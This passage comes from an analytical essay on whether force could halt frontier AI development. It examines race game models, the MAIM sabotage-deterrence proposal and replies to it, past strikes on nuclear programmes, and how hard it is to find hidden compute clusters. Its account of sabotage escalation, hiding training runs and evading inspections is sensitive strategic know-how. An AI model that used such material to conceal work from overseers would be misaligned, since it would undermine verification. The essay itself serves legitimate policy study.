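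The model contains no attacks, though Abraham and colleagues include conflict between great powers among the possible costs in c. Preparing for war might therefore raise c above 16 and remove the temptation to cheat a cautious rival, but it would not make either country expect caution from the other. If Sudria takes Norland's preparations as evidence that Norland is accelerating, Sudria's best reply in this model is to accelerate, however large c is.

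Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts for many rounds, with AGI possibly arriving in any of them. While they wait, the countries earn ordinary returns from their investments. In this model, cooperation is easier when AGI looks distant. Suppose c is 10 and each country picks one strategy and keeps to it. Caution then has to return about 0.7 more per round than accelerating alone would if AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each round, and 6 more if the chance is 50 percent.

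If the countries can react to each other, each can also threaten to accelerate permanently once the other does. This threat can sustain caution without force, provided that AGI is unlikely to arrive soon, cheating is detected, and both countries do better when both are cautious than when both accelerate. The threat weakens as AGI approaches, because a country that cheats may build AGI before the other's response can harm it. Military threats would matter most at that stage, when governments would have the least time to think.

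The model assumes that both governments have the same information and agree about the risks and rewards, which Abraham and colleagues list as a limitation. A government is most likely to consider imposing a halt when the two disagree. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) builds further game models of the competition and finds that accumulating existential risks could create conditions for cooperation. This result also depends on leaders noticing the risks.

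### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* sets out the most influential plan for using the threat of attack to restrain AI, without asking anyone to halt. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published it in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI. They argue that no great power would let a rival build a superintelligence, because the rival could use it to dominate everyone else or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Other states would therefore sabotage the project before it was finished. Since governments can foresee this, they should hesitate to begin.

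Hendrycks and colleagues say that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture" that the AI superpowers face. They think it needs no treaty, only a shared understanding that large AI projects are vulnerable, and as evidence of vulnerability they cite the size of data centres, the weak security of AI companies and the lack of any defence against hypersonic missiles. Their claim is hard to verify because governments keep sabotage and plans for it secret. Even if AI projects are easy to sabotage, governments may not be willing to do it, and the threat cannot restrain leaders who have not thought about it.

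The sabotage would escalate in steps. States would begin with espionage, then covertly interfere with a project so that it produced poor results. If that failed, they could launch open cyberattacks on its computers or power supply. Physical strikes on data centres would come next, though Hendrycks and colleagues think these will probably be unnecessary. The final steps would be threats against targets unrelated to AI, and wider hostilities.

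They do not expect the standoff to remain stable on its own, so they propose measures to maintain it. Governments would explain the escalation ladder to each other in advance, so that nobody mistook a cyberattack on a training run for the start of a general war. They would develop better cyber tools to reduce the need for bombs, and build large data centres far from cities. They would also keep advanced chips away from terrorists and reckless governments, and agree not to fortify their AI projects. The precedent for leaving projects unfortified is the 1972 treaty that limited American and Soviet missile defences so that each country stayed vulnerable to the other.

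States would also need to distinguish a bid for superintelligence from everyday AI services. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest inspections, perhaps carried out by AI systems that report only whether a site is obeying the rules. A more ambitious version would include a joint off-switch. If the standoff held and relations improved, the powers could later develop a superintelligence together, slowly and under international supervision.

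Because MAIM leaves most AI development alone, a state gives up much less by holding back than it would under a complete halt. In the racing model, H might be 30 instead of 10, so a weaker threat would be enough to deter racing. Supporters of a halt would object that MAIM still leads to superintelligence in the end and relies on a slow, supervised project being safe.

Hendrycks and colleagues briefly dismiss a voluntary moratorium, arguing that armed forces want the capabilities it would treat as warning signs, such as hacking and autonomous operation. In their view, without a way to check compliance, each side would suspect the other of secret work and continue its own. They add that "without the threat of force", states will break treaties.

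A supporter of preparing for war can agree with all of this and answer that the halt should be backed by force. The objection about secret work is harder to answer, but it also applies to MAIM, since nobody can sabotage a project they don't know about. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, argues that the threat of sabotage would give governments a reason to accept inspections they would otherwise put off. This is plausible, and it implies that deterrence can lead to a verified halt, so the earlier dismissal looks too quick.

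### Sabotage and nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction, the standoff in which two nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could destroy the other in reply. The comparison is weak in an important respect, because a nuclear attacker would lose far more from retaliation than it could hope to gain, whereas a racing state may lose to sabotage only the AI programme it would have to give up anyway if it obeyed.

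In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja quote this objection from the RAND commentary *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). They attribute a similar one to David Abecassis, who helped draft the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's agreement.

The racing model makes the problem clear. Suppose sabotage leaves Sudria exactly where it would have been if it had held back, with a value of H. Racing then pays when

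(1 − q)pV + qH > H,

which simplifies to pV > H for any q below 1. With pV at 50 and H at 10, Sudria should race even if it expects sabotage to succeed 99 times out of 100. If the sabotage also wastes 10 points of investment, racing still pays until q reaches 0.8. To deter Sudria at a lower q, Norland has to threaten something more painful, and more painful threats are closer to war.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't prevent the race. Escalating sabotage would show the racing state how alarmed its rivals were. Fear of sabotage would also force it to divert money from research to protection, or steer it towards less dangerous methods. If it kept going and fortified its sites, others would know its intentions and could "justifiably consider sober next steps". Hendrycks and Khoja don't specify these steps, but their escalation ladder ends in wider hostilities.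 MAIM might therefore delay a determined state for some time, but its rivals would then face the same choice about war as before.

Hendrycks and Khoja also say that critics should not judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, two researchers who follow AI policy, had objected that retaliation under MAIM would be unreliable and that the attacker might remain unknown. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is to stop the project before it succeeds, which requires neither retaliation nor a known attacker. A state that expects its project to be stopped has less reason to pursue it, even if it doesn't know who would stop it.

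This is a good reply to the narrow objection, but the difference also makes MAIM less stable. A nervous government can wait under mutual assured destruction because it could still retaliate with missiles that survived an attack, but under MAIM it has to act before the rival's project is finished, possibly on poor information. If Sudria cannot identify the saboteur, it might also blame the wrong country. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran cannot retaliate with nuclear weapons.

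Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and sabotage is self-defence. The reply works if everyone knows a project is a bid for dominance. In practice, the project's builder will say it is developing medicines or protecting itself from a rival, and some of this may be true.

### Where the red line would be

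A threat is easier to obey if the target knows what will trigger it. Nuclear deterrence has a fairly clear trigger, since a nuclear explosion is hard to overlook, but AI improves gradually. Delaney, in his analysis for IAPS, suggests that the United States could expand its chip stocks and training runs in small steps, so that no single step seemed worth a war.

Hendrycks and Khoja draw the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help and build their own successors. This is sensible, since they see it as the most likely way for one state to leap ahead and also a likely way to lose control. They distinguish it from research in which AI only assists people. But a company could hand a third of its research to AI one year and two thirds the next, and as long as human managers still approved the results, it could truthfully say that the process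 was not fully autonomous.

According to Hendrycks and Khoja, Abecassis also objects that a recursion could finish in days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. They reply that in most projections it takes months or years. If those projections are wrong, Hendrycks and Khoja would use inspections to enforce an earlier line with a wider margin. An earlier line is safer, but it also forbids work that is less obviously dangerous, so a threat to fight over it is less credible.

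Their main answer is that deterrence has never required precisely defined red lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on essential services could prompt a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Governments can also clarify their positions over time, and early sabotage can serve as a warning.

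The example offers limited reassurance, because nobody knows whether the vague threat protected the grid or rivals simply had no reason to attack it. Attacking a power grid also requires a decision, whereas a government could cross a line in AI research gradually, while its officials were still arguing about how to define it. Vagueness may be tolerable when a mistake leads to a failed training run, but it is much more dangerous when the next step is an air raid.

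### How likely an attack would be

Delaney is one of the few writers to put odds on MAIM. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States had ASI. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would carry out sabotage or attacks that delayed American development by at least six months. If that happened, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Together, these estimates put the chance of all three at about 25 percent.

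These are one analyst's judgements, and a six-month delay is far short of a lasting halt. The estimate still matters for preparation because it implies a 75 percent chance that the threat of sabotage does not restrain the race in this way. Delaney also notes that China could hesitate because nuclear powers have never fought a major war directly against each other. But he thinks China might accept limits on its own development in return for American limits, which would make it easier for the United States to give way.

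Mueller points out that leaders who are afraid will attack only if they also decide that attacking is a good idea. China might prefer to let American companies do the expensive work, then copy the results and put them to better use. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, uncertainty can strengthen the pressure to act early, but it can also discourage leaders from taking great risks against a danger whose size and timing are unclear.

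Mueller sorts the ways to avert such an attack into three groups. Sudria could hide and fortify its programme, threaten to retaliate against Norland, or reassure Norland, for example by opening its sites or sharing technology. Only reassurance would bring a halt closer, but a threatened government may well choose the other two, because it can begin them without trusting anyone.

Some analysts would reduce the danger without threatening attacks. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, want the United States to become more resilient and develop ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces, whoever gets AGI first. The essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes an alternative to MAIM based on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Neither approach would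 stop a country that was about to build an uncontrollable ASI, which is the danger that most worries supporters of a halt.

Resilience would still make it safer for Norland to hold back and give Norland less reason to attack out of fear of falling behind, but it would not make Sudria feel safer. If Norland's new defences could also stop Sudria's missiles, Sudria would have another reason to race.

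## What attacks on weapons programmes have achieved

Supporters of force often point to nuclear history. Scher and colleagues cite operations against Iran as precedents for their draft agreement, and Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to the same campaign. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* lists more than a dozen attacks since 1941 on nuclear facilities in countries that did not yet have the bomb, and many more that governments considered and abandoned.

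A nuclear weapon needs either highly enriched uranium, which comes from enrichment plants, or plutonium, which forms in reactors. Attackers have mostly aimed at these plants and reactors because they are large, expensive and slow to replace.

### Single reactors in Iraq and Syria

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied research reactor near Baghdad. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, had been inspecting it. The Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin, said that Saddam Hussein would otherwise have built several bombs and destroyed Israel. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, and Iraq never rebuilt the reactor.

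The raid on Osirak had a much less satisfactory effect on Iraq's ambitions. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) used new Iraqi sources and found that the attack set off a secret nuclear weapons programme where none had existed. The attack also forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route. Even so, and despite gross inefficiency, Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability ten years later. Braut-Hegghammer's Belfer Center policy brief, *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, adds that Iraq wanted the know-how from Osirak in case it later acquired a more suitable reactor that inspectors did not monitor, and did not mean to make plutonium for weapons at Osirak itself. Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the “Success” at Osiraq* also doubts that the raid succeeded, partly because the reactor was poorly equipped to produce plutonium.

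A defender of the raid can reply that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991, and that nobody can rule out that Saddam would have decided to build one even without the raid, once his scientists knew how. But the raid's reputation depends heavily on Saddam's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, because the war that followed interrupted his programme. If he had waited a few years, Osirak might now be the standard example of an attack that backfired.

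The bombing in 1991 did not eliminate Iraq's nuclear programme either. Some nuclear facilities escaped damage, partly because the United States did not know they existed or where they were. UN inspectors, whom Iraq had to admit after its defeat, found and dismantled most of what the bombs had missed. In 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq again for obstructing inspections, but only one of their targets seems to have had any connection with the nuclear programme.

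In an article on Iran, Braut-Hegghammer asks what an attacker intends to do with the time it gains. She sees three options: more strikes, containment and regime change. She thinks all three went badly in Iraq between 1991 and 2003. She may be too hard on containment, because American investigators who searched the country after the 2003 invasion concluded that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear programme.

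Syria is the strongest example for supporters of force. In September 2007 Israel bombed a reactor that Syria was secretly building at al-Kibar with North Korean help. The reactor had not yet started operating. Syria bulldozed the ruins, apparently to keep inspectors from learning more, and did not retaliate. Few governments condemned the raid, and no evidence has emerged that Syria built another reactor.

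Israel had asked the United States to bomb al-Kibar. President George W. Bush thought the mission would be easy for the air force, but he declined because he expected a severe political reaction to an attack without warning or public justification. The reaction to Israel's own raid was mild.

Syria had only one important site, depended on a foreign supplier and had little expertise of its own. The civil war that began three and a half years after the raid would also have made a new programme very difficult. The raid alone may have ended the programme, but nobody can be certain.

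### Iran since June 2025

Iran had several sites and could enrich uranium without foreign help. Israel began bombing them on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June. Both wanted to destroy Iran's ability to make material for a bomb. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reported that the 12-day campaign destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating. Iranian officials later said the country had stopped enriching because of the damage, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*.

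That was a substantial result, though estimates of the delay differed widely. American officials claimed about two years, while a leaked early assessment by the Pentagon's intelligence agency put it at a few months.

Much of the disagreement is about what happened to the uranium. Before the attack, Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to as much as 60 percent, a short step from the roughly 90 percent used in weapons. By the IAEA's measure, that would be enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. The IAEA and Western powers believed early in 2026 that most of it had survived, the Indian news site ThePrint reported. The agency has named a tunnel complex at Isfahan as a storage site, according to the Institute for Science and International Security (2026), an American research group.

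Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA in late June 2025 under a law its parliament passed (Xinhua, *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council*, 2026). It has since let inspectors visit undamaged sites, such as the Bushehr power station, but none of the bombed ones. In November 2026 the IAEA said it could not conclude that Iran had kept all its declared nuclear material in peaceful use (Arab News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*).

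The attack also prevented the IAEA from inspecting another enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Iran declared the plant on 12 June 2025, and the agency planned to inspect it on 13 June, the day the bombing started. Seventeen months later the agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

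On 28 February 2026 Israel and the United States attacked again, starting a much larger war. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel and American bases, and tightened its control of the Strait of Hormuz, a vital route for the world's oil. In June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war, which gave them 60 days to negotiate a final agreement, but they missed the deadline, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026). The attackers also hit nuclear facilities, but without inspectors, nobody outside Iran can say with much confidence how much longer these strikes delayed its nuclear programme.

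Iran denies that it wants a nuclear bomb. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of its Supreme National Security Council, said in September that the country still followed the late supreme leader Ali Khamenei's religious decree against nuclear weapons. He said Iran had not decided whether to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which obliges it to forgo nuclear weapons and admit inspectors. He added, "we do not know what will happen in the future."

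Other Iranians want to go further. *Iran's NPT exit debate* (2026), from the state broadcaster Press TV, described growing calls to reconsider membership of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, including from the Assembly of Experts, the body that chooses the supreme leader. Hossein Mousavian, a former Iranian diplomat, wrote on the news site Tabnak that one member of parliament called in September for weapons tests as soon as possible. Mousavian does not think this shows that Iran has decided to build a bomb, but he thinks the taboo on openly asking for one is breaking down. He opposes building one because Iran might be attacked before it had a working deterrent.

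President Masoud Pezeshkian has said that Iran would accept inspections as part of a wider agreement, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). But the head of Iran's atomic agency says the IAEA must first condemn the attacks, and the foreign minister calls giving up the enriched uranium a "red line". Iran also claims that attackers could use what inspectors learn to choose targets. The Jewish Press editorial *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026) calls such statements pretexts. They may be, but the worry about targets is easier to believe because the United States and Israel have bombed Iran in two successive years.

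Talks had stalled by December. According to The Straits Times' *Iran's president says country is ready for dialogue with US*, President Pezeshkian complained that people who claimed to want dialogue had attacked Iran three times during earlier negotiations. Iran wants a guarantee against further attacks before it negotiates again. Schelling thought a threat needs this assurance, which is hard to give after a surprise attack. Trump has put off a decision on further action until January and says he wants a lasting settlement, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Delays Iran Decision to January*.

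Earlier covert attacks on Iran are closer to what MAIM's supporters have in mind. Around 2010 a computer worm called Stuxnet wrecked about a thousand of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium, but Iran replaced them and went on expanding. In April 2021 an explosion widely attributed to Israel cut off power at the Natanz enrichment plant. Within days Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent for the first time. It may have been looking for a pretext, since it was negotiating over its programme and wanted leverage. But Iran described the move as a response to the sabotage, and the 60 percent uranium it has produced since is the material that most worries inspectors today.

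### North Korea and China

North Korea announced in 1993 that it would leave the NPT after inspectors found irregularities in its nuclear accounts. The following year the United States considered bombing its main nuclear complex, at Yongbyon, to stop it from extracting plutonium. William Perry, the defence secretary, later wrote that the government had been "prepared to risk a war". The government expected enormous losses in such a war, as North Korean artillery could reach Seoul. Former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang, and the two governments negotiated the Agreed Framework, under which North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two civilian reactors.

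North Korea's negotiated freeze lasted about eight years without an attack, longer than even the optimistic estimate of how long the bombing of Iran delayed its programme. North Korea secretly worked on uranium enrichment during the freeze. The agreement collapsed in 2002, and the country tested its first bomb in 2006.

The freeze gives some support to the case for preparation, because American readiness to fight may have made North Korea more willing to bargain. But North Korea was also offered fuel and reactors and faced impending sanctions, so no one can tell how much the military threat contributed.

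Thirty years earlier, the United States had considered attacking China, a far larger country. President John F. Kennedy feared that a Chinese nuclear bomb would transform Asia, and his officials studied sabotage by agents from Taiwan and the use of small nuclear weapons against Chinese plants. In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy in Moscow ask whether the Soviet Union would help restrain China, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was not interested.

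A State Department study in April 1964 advised against attacking China's nuclear weapons programme, because a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify serious political damage or military risks. An attack would probably only delay the programme, and American officials could not be sure they had found all the important plants. In September, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than make an unprovoked attack. China tested one the next month. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, but debris from the explosion showed that China had used uranium. The analysts evidently did not understand the programme well enough to be confident that an attack would stop it.

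Johnson's advisers could accept a nuclear-armed China because they expected to deter it, as they already deterred the Soviet Union. A government that believes ASI would kill everyone could not accept its development on those grounds. It might take military risks that Johnson's advisers refused, but it would still need to know which sites to attack.

China already had nuclear weapons in 1969, when the Soviet Union seriously considered striking its nuclear facilities during their border conflict. Soviet threats probably helped persuade China to negotiate that autumn, but the talks were about the border, and China kept its nuclear weapons and built more.

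Only the two attacks considered against China, neither of which took place, closely resemble imposing a halt on a major power. In 1963 and 1964 China was very large but could not yet retaliate with nuclear weapons. By 1969 it could, but the Soviet Union wanted much less than a halt. The strikes on Iraq and Syria are more like Norland bombing Estmark or Velay. Iran also resembles Estmark, because it was party to a treaty and the IAEA's board had found it in breach the day before the bombing started, though the board had not authorised any attack.

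None of the attackers was enforcing a general halt. The United States kept its own nuclear weapons, and so did Israel, though it has never officially confirmed having them.

### Why successful raids are a misleading sample

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2010) is the best-known statistical study of which states attack each other's nuclear programmes. It covers cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, nuclear facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. Such cases were more likely if the two states had fought each other before, if their foreign policies were far apart, or if the target was highly autocratic.

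Past violent conflict had a coefficient of 2.845, with a standard error of 1.006. If past conflict made no difference, chance would produce a coefficient at least that far from zero only about five times in a thousand. In a logistic model, a common choice for rare events, this coefficient would mean that a history of fighting multiplies the odds about seventeen-fold, though the true multiple could be as low as two or above a hundred. Another team later obtained the same coefficient from the original data and code.

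Fuhrmann and Kreps also found no sign that the prospect of military retaliation or international condemnation deterred states from attacking. This seems to conflict with Fuhrmann's own account of individual cases, in which the United States held back from attacking China and North Korea partly because of the military consequences. India also repeatedly considered bombing Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta in the 1980s, and Indira Gandhi approved a raid but called it off at the last minute. India gave up the idea partly for fear of condemnation. Pakistan, which was considering attacks on Indian plants in return, had the bomb by its 1998 tests.

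Part of the explanation may be that the study counts serious consideration of an attack as well as attacks themselves. Kennedy's plans against China count as a positive case even though no attack took place. The results may therefore be better evidence of why a government starts planning an attack than of why it abandons the plan. The study also excludes targets with nuclear weapons, so it cannot show whether such weapons would have deterred attackers.

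Attackers have mostly bombed weak countries, and none of the major raids targeted a nuclear-armed one. Iraq did fire missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor in 1991, but they missed by a wide margin. Because of this selection of targets, the record is a biased sample for predicting how an attack on Sudria would go.

Suppose a government faces ten hostile programmes, four small and six large. A raid has an 80 percent chance of stopping a small programme and a 20 percent chance of stopping a large one. If the government attacks only the small ones, the historical record will show a success rate of about 80 percent. The average chance of success across all ten programmes is 44 percent, and the chance for a large one is 20 percent.

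Selection could also make raids look less effective than they would be against an ordinary country, because governments may attack the enemies they fear most, and those enemies may be unusually determined to rebuild. But Sudria would hardly be an ordinary country, since it would have refused a halt despite threats and would have large programmes and nuclear weapons.

### Delay, and what the target does with it

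Fuhrmann concludes that past strikes delayed nuclear programmes, but only modestly. Across 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007, peacetime raids caused some delay. Wartime raids were less effective because many missed their targets or the attackers did not know where the important sites were. The raids that caused the longest delays came well before the target country was close to building a bomb, when an attacker has the weakest evidence of danger and the least chance of persuading others that it had to act.

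| Case | Delay | Lasting end | Whether the target hurried or hid its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 1963–64 (no attack) | None | No | No threat to respond to |
| Iraq, 1981 | Disputed | Not from the raid | Both |
| North Korea, 1994 (no attack) | About eight years for plutonium | No | Hid its uranium work |
| Syria, 2007 | No known rebuilding | Apparently | Cleared the site and obstructed inspectors |
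| Iran, June 2025 | A few months to two years, by early estimates | No | Shut inspectors out. No known decision to build a bomb |
| Iran, 2026 war | Unknown | Not so far | Still keeps inspectors out of the bombed sites |

Braut-Hegghammer suggests in her policy brief that the effect of an attack depends on how advanced the target's programme is. A country that has only begun a programme may find it too expensive to start again, especially if suppliers lose interest. One that has mastered the whole process can rebuild faster and has more officials and scientists with a stake in continuing. For countries in between, an attack makes a bomb more expensive but also gives the government a stronger reason to want one. She predicted in 2011 that attacking Iran could lead it to acquire a bomb sooner. There is no evidence so far that this has happened, but the loss of inspections makes the prediction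 harder to test.

A little arithmetic shows how an attack can destroy years of work and still bring the bomb closer. Let r be the years a programme still needs, D the years of work that the attack destroys, and k the factor by which the country speeds up afterwards. The programme then finishes

(r + D) / k

years after the attack. The attack gains time only if D is greater than (k − 1) × r.

Suppose a country is working slowly and is ten years from a bomb. An attack destroys five years of work, leaving fifteen years' work at the old pace, but the frightened government doubles the pace and finishes in 7.5 years. An unhurried programme is the easiest to speed up, and by Braut-Hegghammer's account Iraq did not have a weapons programme before 1981. If a country is only a year from a bomb and loses half a year of work, it will finish in nine months if it doubles its pace.

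These examples assume that the government can double the pace, which it may be unable to do if the attack has also destroyed its economy or cut off its supplies. After 1991, sanctions and inspections kept Iraq from rebuilding at all. Norland would need similar control over Sudria, and Iraq accepted such control only after losing a war.

Hidden work is also harder to attack a second time. Braut-Hegghammer warns that a successful strike can create a false sense of security abroad while the target continues its work in secret. After the 1981 strike on Osirak, the outside world did not discover the full extent of Iraq's secret programme until inspectors arrived ten years later.

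## Whether force could stop AI development

Advanced AI depends on chips much as a nuclear bomb depends on uranium or plutonium, and the largest collections of chips are at least as conspicuous as an enrichment plant. But the amount of uranium needed for a bomb hardly changes, while the number of chips needed for an AI system of a given ability keeps falling. To impose a halt on Sudria, Norland would have to find Sudria's programme, disable it and keep it from restarting. Each of these tasks gets harder as the programme needs fewer chips.

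### What outsiders can see

Scher and colleagues compare the 700 watts used by one H100 chip to the power use of an average American home. A cluster of 100,000 chips therefore needs as much electricity as a city, along with cooling equipment, and its transmission lines are visible in public satellite images. A cluster of 16 chips uses as much power as 16 homes and could fit in an office.

The halt's limit on training runs determines how small a cluster Norland has to find. The draft agreement would ban any run above 10^24 operations, a level some models had already passed by 2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about three times that many. The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would need to reach the limit if their chips ran at half their top speed in a low-precision format. It also shows how hard Scher and colleagues think each cluster would be to find.

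| H100 chips, or the equivalent | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Difficulty of finding the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | Just over a day | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | About 4 months | Quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 2 years | Likely to be very challenging |

The draft lets people keep up to 16 chips outside monitored sites because a training run on so few would take two years to reach the limit, which is impractical. To stop Sudria from crossing the limit within four months, Norland would have to find every cluster of more than about 100 chips.

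Norland might settle for stopping only the very largest sites, which it could find. If ASI needed a training run a thousand times larger than the limit, 100,000 chips would take about four months and 10,000 chips more than three years, so smaller sites would not matter for now. But nobody knows how large a run ASI would need, so Scher and colleagues set the limit low to leave a margin for error and for better methods.

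Under an agreement, inspectors could use compulsory declarations, sales records, interviews and visits to find the smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues rate satellites as very useful for finding clusters of 10,000 chips or more, somewhat useful at 1,000, and no use at 100. In an imposed halt, Norland would have to rely on its satellites, its spies, any defectors, and the sales records of companies in friendly countries. Those records would be incomplete. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China.

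Norland could know where Sudria's chips were without knowing what Sudria was doing with them. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a critique of MAIM, that chips, computing power and data centres are poor guides to progress. New algorithms, new model designs and ways to learn from less data may matter just as much, and they are far harder to see from outside. His example is DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025. It cost much less to develop than the leading American models, and senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations admitted that it had surprised them.

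Arnold worries about errors in both directions. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service and mistake it for an attempt to build superintelligence, or they might miss a new design that put China ahead. Even good intelligence would leave a real risk of both errors. Suppose Norland's analysts examine 200 large computing sites in Sudria, two of which are running forbidden training. The analysts recognise a forbidden site 90 percent of the time and wrongly suspect an innocent one 5 percent of the time. On average, they will flag about twelve sites, ten of them innocent, and there is a 19 percent chance that they will miss at least one of the two forbidden sites. Norland could wait for better evidence, but the training would continue in the meantime.

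Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict in any race to ASI, with or without MAIM. That is a fair defence of MAIM, but it doesn't help a government decide which buildings to attack. It is more useful to Norland that large data centres are hard to put underground. While that remains true, Sudria probably could not hide a frontier training run, though it could hide the research that would make a smaller run sufficient.

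*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) separates three problems because they call for different answers. A secret cluster is hard to detect. If Sudria spreads one training run across several companies or countries, inspectors may see every part and still fail to add them together. Better algorithms are even harder to deal with, because they make the limit out of date. Bombing might help with the first two problems, but not with better algorithms.

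### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

The Iran war of 2026 showed how attacks can damage large data centres. In early March, Iranian drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates run by Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, and another drone damaged a site in Bahrain when it landed nearby, according to AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026). AWS reported structural damage, loss of power and, in some places, water damage from putting out fires. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed responsibility and said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the American military. The Guards were not trying to stop AI development, and the sites ran ordinary services for businesses.

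AWS divides each of its regions into at least three separate zones so that if one data centre fails, others can take over. Drone strikes badly impaired two of the three zones in the Emirates at once, according to Business Standard's *Amazon Web Services' data centres in UAE, Bahrain damaged by drone strikes*. Fox Business' *Amazon data centers damaged by drone strikes in the Middle East* reported that AWS at first said recovery could take at least a day.

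In mid-September, AWS announced that it could not restore access to its Bahrain region, where a second zone had failed in April, or to one of its three zones in the Emirates. It said the damage in Bahrain exceeded what its services were designed to withstand, according to Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*. AWS was still trying to recover services in the other two Emirati zones and promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

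Most customers recovered much sooner than the buildings. The attacks interrupted some banking, but most customers in Bahrain moved to other AWS regions before the second zone failed, and others restored their work from backups. The customers who permanently lost data had no copy outside the damaged zones.

The attacks support the claim that data centres are easy to damage and slow to repair. They also show that this may matter little to an owner with sites elsewhere. Amazon has 39 regions worldwide, and Haranas reported that the company planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure. A large training run is harder to move than a bank's website because it needs thousands of chips working closely together, but Sudria could move one if it had a second large site or could rent one abroad. To prevent this, Norland would have to hit all of Sudria's large sites at about the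 same time and persuade other countries not to rent chips to Sudria.

Reuters reported that the Emirati government was revising its plans for a major AI data centre and considering dispersed sites, underground facilities and blast-resistant construction. Such sites may be harder for the next attacker to locate and destroy.

### How long the delay would last

Suppose that Norland finds and destroys three quarters of Sudria's chips. Sudria can make up for the loss without buying a single new one, because training methods keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen to a third each year. Sudria will be back where it was on the day of the attack once its methods are four times as efficient. In general, the wait in years is

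log(1 ÷ share of chips left) ÷ log(yearly improvement in efficiency).

If a quarter of the chips were left and methods improved threefold each year, better methods would make up for the lost chips in log 4 ÷ log 3 = 1.26 years, or about 15 months. If methods improved sixfold each year, it would take about 9 months.

| Chips destroyed | Delay at 3× a year | Delay at 6× a year |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 8 months | 5 months |
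| Three quarters | 15 months | 9 months |
| 90 percent | 25 months | 15 months |
| 99 percent | 50 months | 31 months |

Even an attack that destroyed 99 percent of Sudria's chips, which would require extraordinary intelligence, would delay AI development by only about four years at the slower rate.

The formula assumes that Sudria gets no new chips, that its training runs last as long as before, and that its methods keep improving at the same pace. The last assumption may overstate Sudria's progress, because researchers test new methods on chips, and a country that had lost most of its chips would probably improve its methods more slowly. It could still read what researchers published abroad, unless the halt had stopped their work too.

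The assumption about training runs favors Norland too much. If Sudria had planned to train a system for 100 days, it could use the remaining quarter of its chips for 400 days and finish 300 days late, even without improving its methods.

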